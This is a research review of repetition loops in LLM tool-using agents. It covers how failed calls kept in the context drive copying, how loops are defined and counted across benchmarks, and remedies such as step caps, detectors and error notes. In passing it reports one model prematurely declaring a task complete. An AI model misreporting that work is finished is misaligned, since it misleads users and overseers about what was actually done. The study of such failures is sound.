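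The different wrong call was a control that tested whether any failure would have the same effect. With this substitute, most of the effect disappeared. Some copying was bound to remain because the substitute shared most of its tokens with the original call.

A bare note that an attempt failed did at least as well as the full description, so the benefit comes from removing the failed call rather than from Gumaan's wording of the description. But the bare note doesn't help the model write a better call. In the invented example, the agent still has to learn from somewhere else that the current version is 8.

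### Letting the agent choose its own actions

The figures above are probabilities for calls that Gumaan constructed. To see whether the effect matters in use, Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 office tasks with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The six harnesses differed in what they did after a failed call. An exact repeat is a failed call that matches an earlier failed call in the same run character for character. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and had repeated an action.

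| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that were exact repeats | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Kept both, with a "do not repeat" instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed step | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Kept both, with a decoder ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
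| Used the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

Deleting the failed step did worst by far, even though it removes the text that the model might copy. The reason is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so gives the same output for the same input. Deleting the failure restores the exact input that produced it. If the harness deleted the version conflict on record 2081, a deterministic model would send version 7 again and get the same error, which the harness would delete again.

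The 80% is close to the maximum. If an agent makes one good call and then the same bad call five times, four of its five failures are repeats. Gumaan shows one such run, in which the agent converted 88 kilometres to miles and then spent its last five steps on one faulty command to save the result.

Gumaan concludes from these runs that a harness should always change the context after a failure, but never by adding the failed call. The standard record adds that call, and deleting it leaves the context as it was before the call. Replacing the call with a description changes the context without adding the call.

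The decoder ban leaves the context unchanged and prevents the model from writing the same failed call again. The harness keeps a list of failed calls, and when the model has written all but the last token of one of them, the harness blocks the last token. Blocking the first token would often block the corrected call too, because the two calls often begin the same way.

In the run with the kilometres, the ban stopped the exact repeat, but the agent kept the faulty command and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. These variants count as new calls, even in a second count that ignores spacing and the order of arguments. The 8% therefore understates how often the agent was still stuck on the same idea.

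With only 24 tasks, some of the differences may be due to chance. The increase from deletion and the decrease from the ban are clear, but the 95% intervals for the decreases from the description and the instruction both include no change.

The agent repeated itself less but did not solve more tasks. With the ban it still solved 10 of 24, and with the description it solved 8, a drop that may also be chance. A ban can keep the agent from wasting steps, but it doesn't show it which call to make. This model also made more basic errors. In 18% of its actions it wrote ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting. Larger models should make fewer such errors, so they might use the saved steps better, but the experiment did not test this.

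The instruction raised the number of solved tasks to 14, and that increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. Gumaan reports it without claiming to know the cause, which seems right for a difference of four tasks. (In one passage Gumaan writes that the description raised success and that the instruction increased repetition. The results table shows the opposite on both counts, and the figures here follow the table.)

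Gumaan also warns that getting an agent out of a loop is not always an improvement, because an agent that keeps trying new calls after several failures can do more damage than a stuck one. On record 2081, for example, leaving the loop would have let the rejected edit through.

### The case for starting again with a clean context

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends the very step that did worst in these runs, which is to clear the failure from the context before trying again. The recommendation comes from a mathematical model, the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. In this model, an attempt is a chain of *T* tool calls that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its text stays in the context and raises the error rate for each call to ε₁ on every later attempt. The probability that a whole attempt succeeds is then

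p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ for the first attempt, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ for each later one.

An agent with *K* attempts fails overall only if the first attempt fails and all *K* − 1 contaminated attempts fail too. Its probability of success is therefore

P(contaminated) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

If the harness clears the context each time, every attempt has the first attempt's chance of success:

P(clean) = 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

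Because ε₁ is larger than ε₀, p₁ is smaller than p₀, and the clean restart does better whenever there are at least two attempts. The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion assumes that old failures do harm and that a clean attempt is a new, independent draw.

Yang tests the model on published results from Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6% (1 − 0.239³), which is 17.4 points more. The restart model fits the lower figure only if an attempt after a failure succeeds 11.3% of the time (p₁ = 0.113). If each attempt is assumed to take eight tool calls, the error rate per call is 0.034 on the first attempt (ε₀) and 0.239 after a failure (ε₁), about seven times as high.

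Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001. Yang chose one free number, p₁, to match one observed number, so a close fit was guaranteed and is not evidence for or against contamination as the cause of the gap. The assumption of eight calls matters less, since the ratio would be 7.6 with twenty calls.

The more serious problem is that some issues are harder than others. The easy ones tend to get solved at the first attempt, so later attempts face mostly hard ones and fail more often even without contamination. In Yang's own data, another coding agent, USEagent, made five attempts with no earlier failures in its context. It solved 33.2% of the issues at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas five independent attempts with the same success rate would have solved 86.7%. Yang attributes that gap to differences in difficulty and treats it as a separate phenomenon. But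 the same differences could explain some or all of the gap for Verdent, and the fit cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

Yang calculates that clearing the context would let the same three attempts solve 21% more issues, raising the success rate from the observed 81.2% to 98.6%. This assumes that attempts with a cleared context are independent. USEagent's fresh attempts were far from independent, which undermines the estimate.

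The paper also gives a formula for the best number of steps per attempt when the total number of tool calls is fixed. The formula should not be used, because its derivation gets the sign of a second derivative wrong. With the right sign, the formula gives the number of steps that makes success least likely under the paper's own approximation.

The disagreement between Yang and Gumaan depends mostly on how the model picks its tokens. With greedy decoding and tools that respond the same way each time, an agent that removes the failure from its context and tries again will repeat the same attempt. The probability of success then stays at p₀ however many attempts the agent makes, so keeping the failure in the context is better as long as p₁ is above zero. With random sampling, a clean restart is a new draw, and Yang's advice may well be right. Gumaan acknowledges this and limits the finding about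 deletion to deterministic or nearly deterministic agents.

The two papers also remove different things and measure different outcomes. Yang's restart clears a whole failed attempt, whereas Gumaan's harness deleted one failed step and kept the successful steps before it. Yang's model concerns success. Gumaan's results clearly show that deletion increased repetition, but they are only weak evidence that it reduced success, since the agent solved 8 tasks with deletion and 10 without.

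### A puzzle in which false feedback helped

If an unchanged context keeps an agent in a loop, even a meaningless change might get it out. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, came across something like this while studying how language models control a robot. The robot had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The model is not told these dependencies, so it has to work them out by trying moves.

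On the physical robot, OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of every part's position. It needed up to 15 steps to reach that rate with the exact description but only 11 with ordinary colour images, even though it misread the outcome of its actions about 22% of the time with the images, compared with 5% with the description.

Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. They tested this in a simulation by sometimes telling GPT-4o the opposite of what its action had done, such as that a part had moved when it hadn't, or the reverse. The puzzle itself did not change. They ran 30 trials at each of seven rates of false reports, from 0% to 60%. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as false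 reports became more frequent.

Loops followed the opposite pattern. A loop was a sequence of at least three actions that occurred more than once in a trial. About 80% of trials had a loop when the reports were accurate, and this figure was about 26% lower at the noise level where success peaked. Across the experiment, more loops were associated with less success (a correlation of −0.69).

Zenkri and Brock's explanation resembles Gumaan's rule. When a part refuses to move, the puzzle stays as it was, so the model receives the same description as before, with little to prompt a different move. A false report changes that description. However, they call loops only a candidate mechanism. They varied the noise but did not directly vary the loops, so the noise may have helped in some other way. The loops in this puzzle are also repeated sequences of moves, which is not quite the same as repeating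 one call several times in a row. They stress that the extra success does not reflect better reasoning.

Nobody should feed false results to an agent that edits customer records. The study matters here because both models were far larger than Gumaan's, and GPT-4o still got stuck in loops when its feedback was accurate.

### What is unknown about large models

Gumaan's effect got weaker as models grew within the SmolLM2 family, where G went from −23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. The copying term fell from 21.7 to 11.7 nats while the meaning term hardly moved, so the larger models copied less but made no better use of the error. This trend rests on three models, because no other family in the test had more than one size. Size is a poor guide to the effect across families. Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a G of −21.5 nats, and Qwen2.5,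 with 0.5 billion, had −13.9.

A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan cautions against reading this as the size at which failure records start to work as intended. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. The largest model tested is more than 20 times smaller than the predicted threshold, and the trend may not stay linear that far. Copying might keep shrinking, or the error message might at some point begin to outweigh it. Nobody has measured G in a frontier model. Counts of loops in larger agents can't replace that measurement, because they don't show whether copying caused the loops.

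Experiments on other tasks give some idea of what to expect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two failed solutions and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 of the 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The researchers had selected problems that other models solved only some of the time.

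| Model | No failed solution in the context | One failed solution in the context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The two commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, lost far fewer points than the open-weight models, and they lost none on some other problem sets. With so few problems, a drop of 4 to 6 points is weak evidence that a failed solution harms the strongest models at all. The harm to the open-weight models is large and appears across mathematics, science, code and puzzles.

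Accuracy still dropped substantially on most of the benchmarks when the prompt labelled the draft as incorrect and warned against copying it. The researchers also looked at the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because the structure of two solutions can be compared exactly there. Models that had seen a failed solution wrote new ones that were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch. Both findings match Gumaan's result for tool calls, where seeing a failed attempt made the model more likely to produce something similar, and stating that it had failed did little to help. But a long mathematical solution differs from a tool call, and the drafts often came from other models.

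*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested a much simpler task. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it must add one word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then checked whether it added correctly at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. This held even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect when the history had no errors.

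Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use models of this kind, which is some reason to expect less trouble from them. But when Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 as a reasoning model, the 32-billion-parameter version lost more than 23 points. The results may differ because each turn of the addition task is a new sum, which a model can work out from the numbers without using its old mistakes, while in the mathematics test the context holds a worked attempt at the same problem. An agent deciding what to do after a failed call also has an earlier attempt at the same problem in its context.

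The tendency to repeat a failed call is also often too weak to determine what a model does next. Woo and colleagues tested open models, all larger than Gumaan's, and most of them usually did not repeat a call even after a transient error.

### What training may contribute

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the problem starts in the first stage of training, when all of these models learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Text that contains many errors is likely to contain more, so a model that predicts text well will tend to follow its own errors with further errors. This would explain why larger models are still affected, since they are better at predicting text. It might also explain why the thinking models were not affected, because their developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task rather than the most likely continuation.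 However, a harness usually removes the reasoning from earlier turns before it queries a thinking model again, and that alone could weaken the influence of old mistakes. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a bias that looks even more like a repetition loop. Models played a game with ten options that gave different rewards, and their context listed earlier choices and the rewards received. Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters tended to pick whichever option appeared most often in the list, even if its reward was low, and grew more certain of that option the more often it appeared. The 27-billion version picked the most frequent option only 14% of the time and favoured the most rewarding option it had seen so far. The paper suggests that the bias is left over from pre-training and that reinforcement learning might correct it. The comparison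 between the two models is limited evidence for this because both went through pre-training. It shows only that the larger one is less prone to the bias.

An experiment that changed a model's training gives stronger evidence that training matters. Cheng and colleagues further trained GPT-OSS-20B, the model most harmed by failed solutions, on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the model checked a faulty draft, judged it wrong, and solved the problem from scratch. In the other half, the draft was right and the model reused its answer. After this training, accuracy with one failed solution in the context rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on the selected AIME 2024 problems, compared with 51.9% for the original model with no draft. On AIME 2025 it rose by only two points. The trained model also made worse use of correct drafts. Training can therefore teach a model to start afresh to some extent, but the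 model then also ignores some context that would have helped.

Agents may also repeat failed calls because of how developers train them to use tools. A model trained only on runs in which nothing went wrong sees few examples of an agent getting an error and then making a different call. It would then fall back on its general tendencies in continuing text, which make it more likely to repeat the call already in the context. This argument is plausible, and the gains from Cheng and colleagues' training are consistent with it, but those gains come from mathematics problems and do not isolate the effect of leaving failures out. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of the same model, one on clean runs only and one on runs that also include failed calls and the different calls that followed, and then comparing their corrective gains.

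## How are repetition loops detected, and how common are they?

A harness that stops loops and a researcher who counts them both need a rule for when two steps are the same. Gumaan counted only exact repeats of a failed call, while Zenkri and Brock counted recurring sequences of moves. The same run can contain a loop under one definition and none under another, so a loop rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

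### Five ways to recognise a loop

In the rules below, aₜ is the agent's tool call at step t, including its arguments, and sₜ is the state of the environment after that call, such as the contents of a database. All five rules use a threshold of three. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the same threshold in *MIRAGE-Bench*, arguing that three repetitions already exceed normal human trial and error.

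| Rule | It flags step t when |
|---|---|
| Byte-identical calls | aₜ = aₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₂ |
| Identical after normalising | N(aₜ) = N(aₜ₋₁) = N(aₜ₋₂) |
| Same hash within a window | At least three of the last w calls, including aₜ, have the hash h(N(aₜ)) |
| Same meaning | A judge decides that the last three steps attempt the same thing without advancing the task |
| No change of state | sₜ = sₜ₋₁ = sₜ₋₂ = sₜ₋₃ |

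N puts a call into a standard form, for example by sorting the arguments, removing stray spaces and filling in default values. A hash, h, is a short code computed from a longer text. The same text always gives the same code, so a harness can compare many steps with little computation.

The first three rules are nested. The normalised rule flags every call that the byte-identical rule flags, and so does the hash rule if its window is at least three steps long. The other two rules don't fit neatly into this order because one depends on a judgment and the other ignores the calls.

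*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a "step loop" as consecutive steps that repeat the same action or intent without advancing the task. The paper's tool, AgentScope, uses a language model to compare candidate stretches of the trajectory in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. In a sample of 20 trajectories, with GPT-4o as the judge, the loop check took about 85 seconds, longer than the check for any other kind of failure. That is acceptable for studying a run afterwards, but much too slow to repeat before every tool call.

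The judge can also be wrong. On 58 trajectories from hand-built agent systems, AgentScope identified the step that caused the failure in only 22% to 34% of cases. These figures cover every kind of failure, and loops may be easier to find than most other failures.

### Ten steps under five rules

In another invented run, the support agent has to import a file of address changes and then enter a new phone number, P, for Maria Lindt in Basel. The import takes a while, so the agent looks up her record in the meantime.

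| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `start_import(file="addresses.csv")` | Job 51 started |
| 2 | `job_status(job=51)` | 40% done |
| 3 | `search_customers(name="Lindt")` | 2081 Bern, 2093 Basel |
| 4 | `job_status(job=51)` | 70% done |
| 5 | `read_record(id=2093)` | Version 7 |
| 6 | `job_status(job=51)` | Finished |
| 7 | `update_record(id=2093, phone=P, version=7)` | Error: current version is 8 |
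| 8 | `update_record(version=7, id=2093, phone=P)` | Same error |
| 9 | `update_record(id=2093, phone=P, version=7)` | Same error |
| 10 | `set_phone(record=2093, number=P, version=7)` | Same error |

The import changed her address after step 5, which raised her record's version to 8. From step 7 on, the agent kept sending an outdated version number. The results below use a five-step window for the hash rule.

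| Rule | Steps flagged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-identical calls | None | Misses the loop |
| Identical after normalising | 9 | Finds the loop, misses step 10 |
| Same hash within a window | 6 and 9 | False alarm at step 6, misses step 10 |
| Same meaning | 9 and 10 | Correct, if the judge is |
| No change of state | 9 and 10 | Correct |

The byte-identical rule misses the repeat at step 8 because the agent put the arguments in a different order. The hash rule flags step 6 because it is the third identical status check in five steps, but each check returned new information, and the agent needed to know when the import had finished. The hash rule also misses step 10, where the agent sends the same failing edit through another tool, which gives the call a new hash.

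Adding the result to the hash would remove the false alarm, since "40% done", "70% done" and "Finished" are different. The three failed updates would still match. However, many services put a timestamp or request number in every reply, and the harness would have to strip these out or no two steps would match. A slow import that returned "running" three times would also still cause a false alarm.

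The state rule does well here partly because the example doesn't count the server's log as state. If it did, each failed update would add a line to the log, so the state would change at every step and the rule would never flag anything. On other tasks, the rule can also flag useful work and miss real loops. An agent that starts by reading three customer records changes nothing, so the rule flags legitimate research. An agent that files the same support ticket three times changes the database each time, so the rule misses the loop.

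### Loops in security puzzles

One of the strictest published counts of repetition loops comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The researchers tested two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by solving a security problem. They counted a run as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments in three or more consecutive turns. This happened in 28.9% of Model E's runs and 12.4% of Model F's.

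In the published example, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. The command looks like a move in a text game, in which case going north three times may have been the correct route. Seah and colleagues say that such repetition means the agent is stuck and unable to learn from earlier actions. The rule can't establish that, because it doesn't use the results of the calls.

They also measured repetition in the models' reasoning, using the Jaccard similarity of consecutive reasoning steps. For two sets A and B, such as the words in two texts, this is

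J(A, B) = number of items in both sets / number of items in either set

A value above 0.75 counted as stagnant reasoning, which occurred in 55.3% of Model E's runs but only 3.6% of Model F's. The gap between the models is far wider for reasoning than for actions. Model F more often repeated a call while its reasoning changed. Model E often wrote nearly the same reasoning without making three identical calls, so a detector that checks only the calls would miss many of its stagnant runs.

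### Loops in a Wikipedia game

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, use a much looser definition. In their game, a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, with at most 30 clicks. At each step it receives the names of the current page and the target, up to 50 links, and a list of the pages it has already visited. A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. They report two measures:

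Loop frequency L = games with a loop / all games

Recovery rate R = games with a loop that the model still won / games with a loop

The difficulty of a game depends on the shortest possible route.

| Difficulty | Shortest route | Model | Loop frequency | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3–4 clicks | Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 62% |
| Medium | 5–6 clicks | Kimi K2 | 73% | 29% |
| Medium | 5–6 clicks | Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 17% |
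| Hard | 7–8 clicks | Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 10% |
| Hard | 7–8 clicks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 12% |

(For Claude Opus 4.5, the main text gives a recovery rate of 1% and the appendix gives 12%. Only the second figure is compatible with the model's overall success rate of 18% on hard games.)

A study should report both how often a model loops and how often it wins after looping. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B, for example, looped equally often on medium games, but Kimi K2 won far more of the games in which it had looped.

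The rule counts some sensible moves as loops. Going back to a well-connected page to try a different link is an ordinary way to search, but it always means visiting a page twice. In one game, Gemini 3 went from the page on the Parthenon to the page on Athens at step 9 and again at step 15. At step 26 it noted that it was going in circles, chose Ephesus instead and won. In another game, after step 8, it alternated almost entirely between the pages on Bawal and Rewari, two places in India, until it ran out of clicks. The rule counts both games as loops, and only the recovery rate distinguishes them.

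Ziomek and colleagues also read the reasoning in 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of which the models lost. The models looped in about two thirds of these games, and in nearly all of those their reasoning explicitly mentioned returning to an earlier page. In many of these looping games, they still kept alternating between neighbouring pages until the game ended, so failing to detect the repetition can't fully explain these models' loops.

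Across models, success fell almost exactly as fast as loop frequency rose, with a regression slope of −1.02. Ziomek and colleagues take this as strong quantitative evidence that models fail to replan. But most of the relationship follows from how the game works. If a model wins every game in which it doesn't loop, its success rate has to be

success = (1 − L) + L × R

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.62 = 0.95 on easy games and 0.23 on hard games, which match its published success rates. So nearly every game it lost contained a loop. This is expected, because losing without a loop would require 30 clicks without returning to any page. When R is low, a slope close to −1 is almost guaranteed, whether loops cause the losses or models that can't find a route end up revisiting pages.

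Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are the most recent models with a numerical loop rate in these studies. Their immediate successors, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, won 29% and 16% of the hard games. According to the study, nearly all models looped in more than 80% of hard games.

### Freezing an agent inside a loop

Counting loops in complete runs mixes two questions, which are how often a model gets into a loop and whether it gets out. Zhang and colleagues isolated the second by starting every model from the same loop. Their method has five steps:

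1. They ran agents based on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B on the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites.
2. A script searched the trajectories for repeated actions. The researchers then checked by hand that the agent's invalid actions had caused the repetition, and not a fault in the website.
3. They saved the full context at the third repetition. They also saved contexts at the sixth, to test more extreme cases.
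4. They gave each saved context to the models under test and asked for the next action only, using greedy decoding.
5. Another model, o4-mini, scored the answer. A model got 2 points for recognising the repetition and changing course, 1 for changing course without mentioning it, and 0 for repeating the action with no sign of awareness.

In one saved case, an agent looking for an old order has clicked link 1492 three times, although the page has no such link. The agent favours page 2 of the order history, then page 1, then page 2 again in its reasoning, but makes the same click each time. A rule based on identical calls would catch this loop, while one based on similar reasoning could miss it.

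The table shows how often each model scored 0. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, because they consider an action that contradicts the agent's history to be a kind of hallucination.

| Model | Saved loops in which it repeated the action again |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
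| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

Two DeepSeek models are missing from the table because some contexts were too long for them, which left their results incomplete.

Most models changed course in roughly two thirds of the cases, so models can often escape a loop of three or six repetitions. Size made little difference within the Qwen family, where a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate by only four points. The newer Claude model did worse than the older one. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, though, because the judge, o4-mini, agreed with human scorers on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. A string comparison could have determined whether the model repeated the action, leaving the judge to assess only awareness.

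The scoring also doesn't clearly cover a model that recognises the loop and repeats the action anyway. Ziomek and colleagues found that the strongest models in the Wikipedia game often did something very similar.

Starting every model from the same context makes the comparison fair, but most models were then continuing a loop that a different model had begun. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, which produced the original trajectories, were near opposite ends of the table, so there is no obvious sign that starting the loops was a disadvantage. The published rates also combine the third and sixth repetitions, so they don't show whether loops get harder to leave as they go on, as Gumaan's measurements on two small models would suggest. The models in the table all date from 2024 and 2025.

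### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 (92%) and Model E (28.9%) are not directly comparable, because the first counts games with any repeated page and the second counts runs with three identical calls in a row. Claude Opus 4.5 could visit a page twice in every game without ever making three identical choices in succession. Every case in *MIRAGE-Bench* already contains a loop, so a model could have a high rate there and still hardly ever get into a loop by itself.

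Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to loop. In one part of the joint exercise, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. An agent with a constant 0.5% chance of starting a loop at each step would loop in 13% of 28-step runs and 49% of 133-step runs. A per-step rate would partly correct for run length, but none of the three studies reports one alongside its loop rates.

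Model E and Model F were tested on the same kinds of puzzle with the same definition of a loop, so their loop rates are more comparable. But Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, while Model E gave up in fewer than 10%. An agent that quits early has less time to repeat itself, so Model F's lower loop rate may partly reflect giving up on hard puzzles, which is a different weakness.

### When the loop is a symptom

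A loop in a failed run may not have caused the failure, because the task may have been impossible or close to it from the start. If the file an agent needs doesn't exist, the agent will fail whether it asks for the file three times or tries three other things.

The joint exercise had several such problems. Both models failed all ten attempts at one puzzle that required downloading a file from the internet. The agent's virtual machine could not resolve the address, although the file opened normally in a browser. In another puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. A model that scanned the transcripts reported internet failures in almost every hard puzzle and very few easy ones. It also found repetitive actions much more often in the hard puzzles. The broken connections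 may have caused both the failed attempts and some of the loops.

Faults in the environment can't account for all of the difference between the two models. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs but only 13% of Model E's, yet Model E looped more. Seah and colleagues also believe that more capable models could have found another way to solve most of the affected puzzles. In the Wikipedia game, every target can be reached from every starting page, yet strong models looped in most of the hard games.

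An agent can get stuck in a loop while trying to stop. In one transcript, Model E wrote in two successive turns that it was giving up because the system was "consistently unresponsive to tool calls". Both turns included a request to the tool for giving up, but the run continued. The harness may not have recognised the request as a tool call. If so, the agent's decision to stop was reasonable, and a fault between the model and the harness caused the loop.

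Seah and colleagues suggest that repetition often triggers giving up in Model F, but they treat it in Model E as a consequence of reasoning that has already stalled. Either could be right, but finding loops and failures in the same transcripts can't show which came first. Model E's results suggest that repetition was not its only problem. Doubling its token budget from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Raising its temperature setting from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes output more random, more than doubled the number of distinct tool messages in one set of puzzles but lowered its average score by 39%.

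A direct test of whether repetition causes failure would prevent the repetition and change nothing else. Gumaan's ban on repeating failed calls comes closest, and it made exact repeats much rarer without changing the number of tasks solved. In that small model, at least, exact repeats were mostly a sign that the agent didn't know what to do next.

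## What stops a loop once it has started?

In the invented import run, the agent sent four updates with an outdated version number, and the basic agent loop would have let it send a fifth. A harness can end such a run with a step limit, which requires no information about what went wrong. Other remedies use more information, so they can sometimes get the agent working again, but they can also be wrong in more ways.

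| Remedy | What triggers it | Cost of a wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Step or cost limit | The run reaches a fixed number of steps, tokens or dollars | A run that was about to succeed ends |
| Detector that halts the run | Repeated calls, or no change of state | A sensible retry or status check ends the run |
| Note about the error | A tool result that looks like a failure | A useless or harmful retry, or giving up too soon |
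| Separate monitor | A second model judges that the agent is stuck | The agent abandons a course that was working |
| Handover to the user | The user steps in, or the agent asks | Lost time, and a user who stops paying attention |

### Step and cost limits

A step limit that rarely stops one model can end most of another's rounds. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, Claude Opus 5 reached a cap of 20 steps in 0.5% of rounds, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it in 89.2%. Doubling the cap raised Gemini's pass rate from 3% to 13%, but 44.1% of its rounds still ended at the cap. Gemini spent many of the extra steps rereading files and repeating commands, and each solved task cost $8.69.

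The 20-step cap prevented a lot of waste for Gemini but also lost 10 tasks in every 100. A step count doesn't show whether an agent is stuck or making slow progress, because both use up steps at the same rate.

A cap that is too low can also stop agents before they recover from errors. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, compared limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 helped every model, apparently because the tighter limit often ended the run before the agent had gathered its evidence or recovered from an error. Raising it from 10 to 15 made almost no difference. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) removed the limit from a test that normally stops agents at 5 million tokens. Some agents did substantially better, but most of the shortfall the test measures remained. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, often declared the task complete too early.

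The harness's response at the limit also matters. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) collected 217 questions about videos for which agents had given no answer. When the harness forced an answer at the limit, every run ended with one, but only 43.8% of the answers were right at the best setting. Warning the model once it had used 65% of its steps cut average token use by about 12%. Forcing an answer is reasonable for a question about a video, but an agent that edits customer records should instead have to report what it has changed and what is left to do, since a forced edit would be a guess.

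### Detectors that halt the run

A loop detector can end a run long before the run reaches a limit. In the import run, the "no change of state" rule would have stopped the agent at its third failed update. The hash rule would have stopped it at step 6, just after the import finished and before the agent tried to enter the phone number.

Halting a run never completes its task; it can only save money and prevent damage. *BAGEN* (2026) scores early stopping by how often a model would wrongly abort a run and what share of the tokens spent on failed runs it would save. A detector's catch rate alone is of little use to a developer, because a rule that halted every run at the second step would catch every loop.

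Many agents in trouble also recover without help. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took 200 points at which its system had judged that an agent was stuck or that its reasoning was unsupported, and let a copy of each agent continue unaided. Of these copies, 33.5% recovered. Not all of the problems were loops, and recovering from one problem does not guarantee finishing the task. But a harness that halted at every one of these points would have ended a fair number of runs that would have recovered.

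A warning is milder than a halt, but it can also do damage. Ji and colleagues describe two runs in a simulated online shop, both monitored by AgentGuard, which applies fixed rules. In the first, a no-progress warning got the agent to stop repeating searches. In the second, the same warning appeared while the agent was correctly choosing options for a product, because choosing them did not change the page. The agent then left the page, lost the options and bought the product without them.

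### Telling the model what kind of error occurred

When a harness can detect why a call failed, it can pass the reason to the agent. Several agent frameworks already do something like this. Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance. But Woo and colleagues, who surveyed such error handlers in October 2026, found no controlled evaluation of them.

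Their own experiments covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the error the same and changed how it reached the model, in five forms:

| Form | Failed call and its result | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | One sentence of guidance, at the end of the tool's message |
| C2 | Removed | A note with the same guidance, normally at the end of the user's earlier message |
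| C3 | Kept | The same note, in a new user turn after the failure |
| C4 | Removed | The same note, in a new user turn |

The note contains the failed call, its arguments and the error, along with guidance for the model that depends on the kind of error. If the error is transient, the guidance is that "retrying the same call is expected to succeed". The guidance for an unrecoverable error is to inform the user.

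The first experiment used 60 made-up scenarios with read-only tools, such as flight status and parcel tracking. After a failure, each model wrote its next action using greedy decoding. The table shows how often each model repeated the call after a transient error, when repeating it was the right response.

| Model | C0: error only | C1: guidance in tool message | C2: note replaces failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
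| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% |

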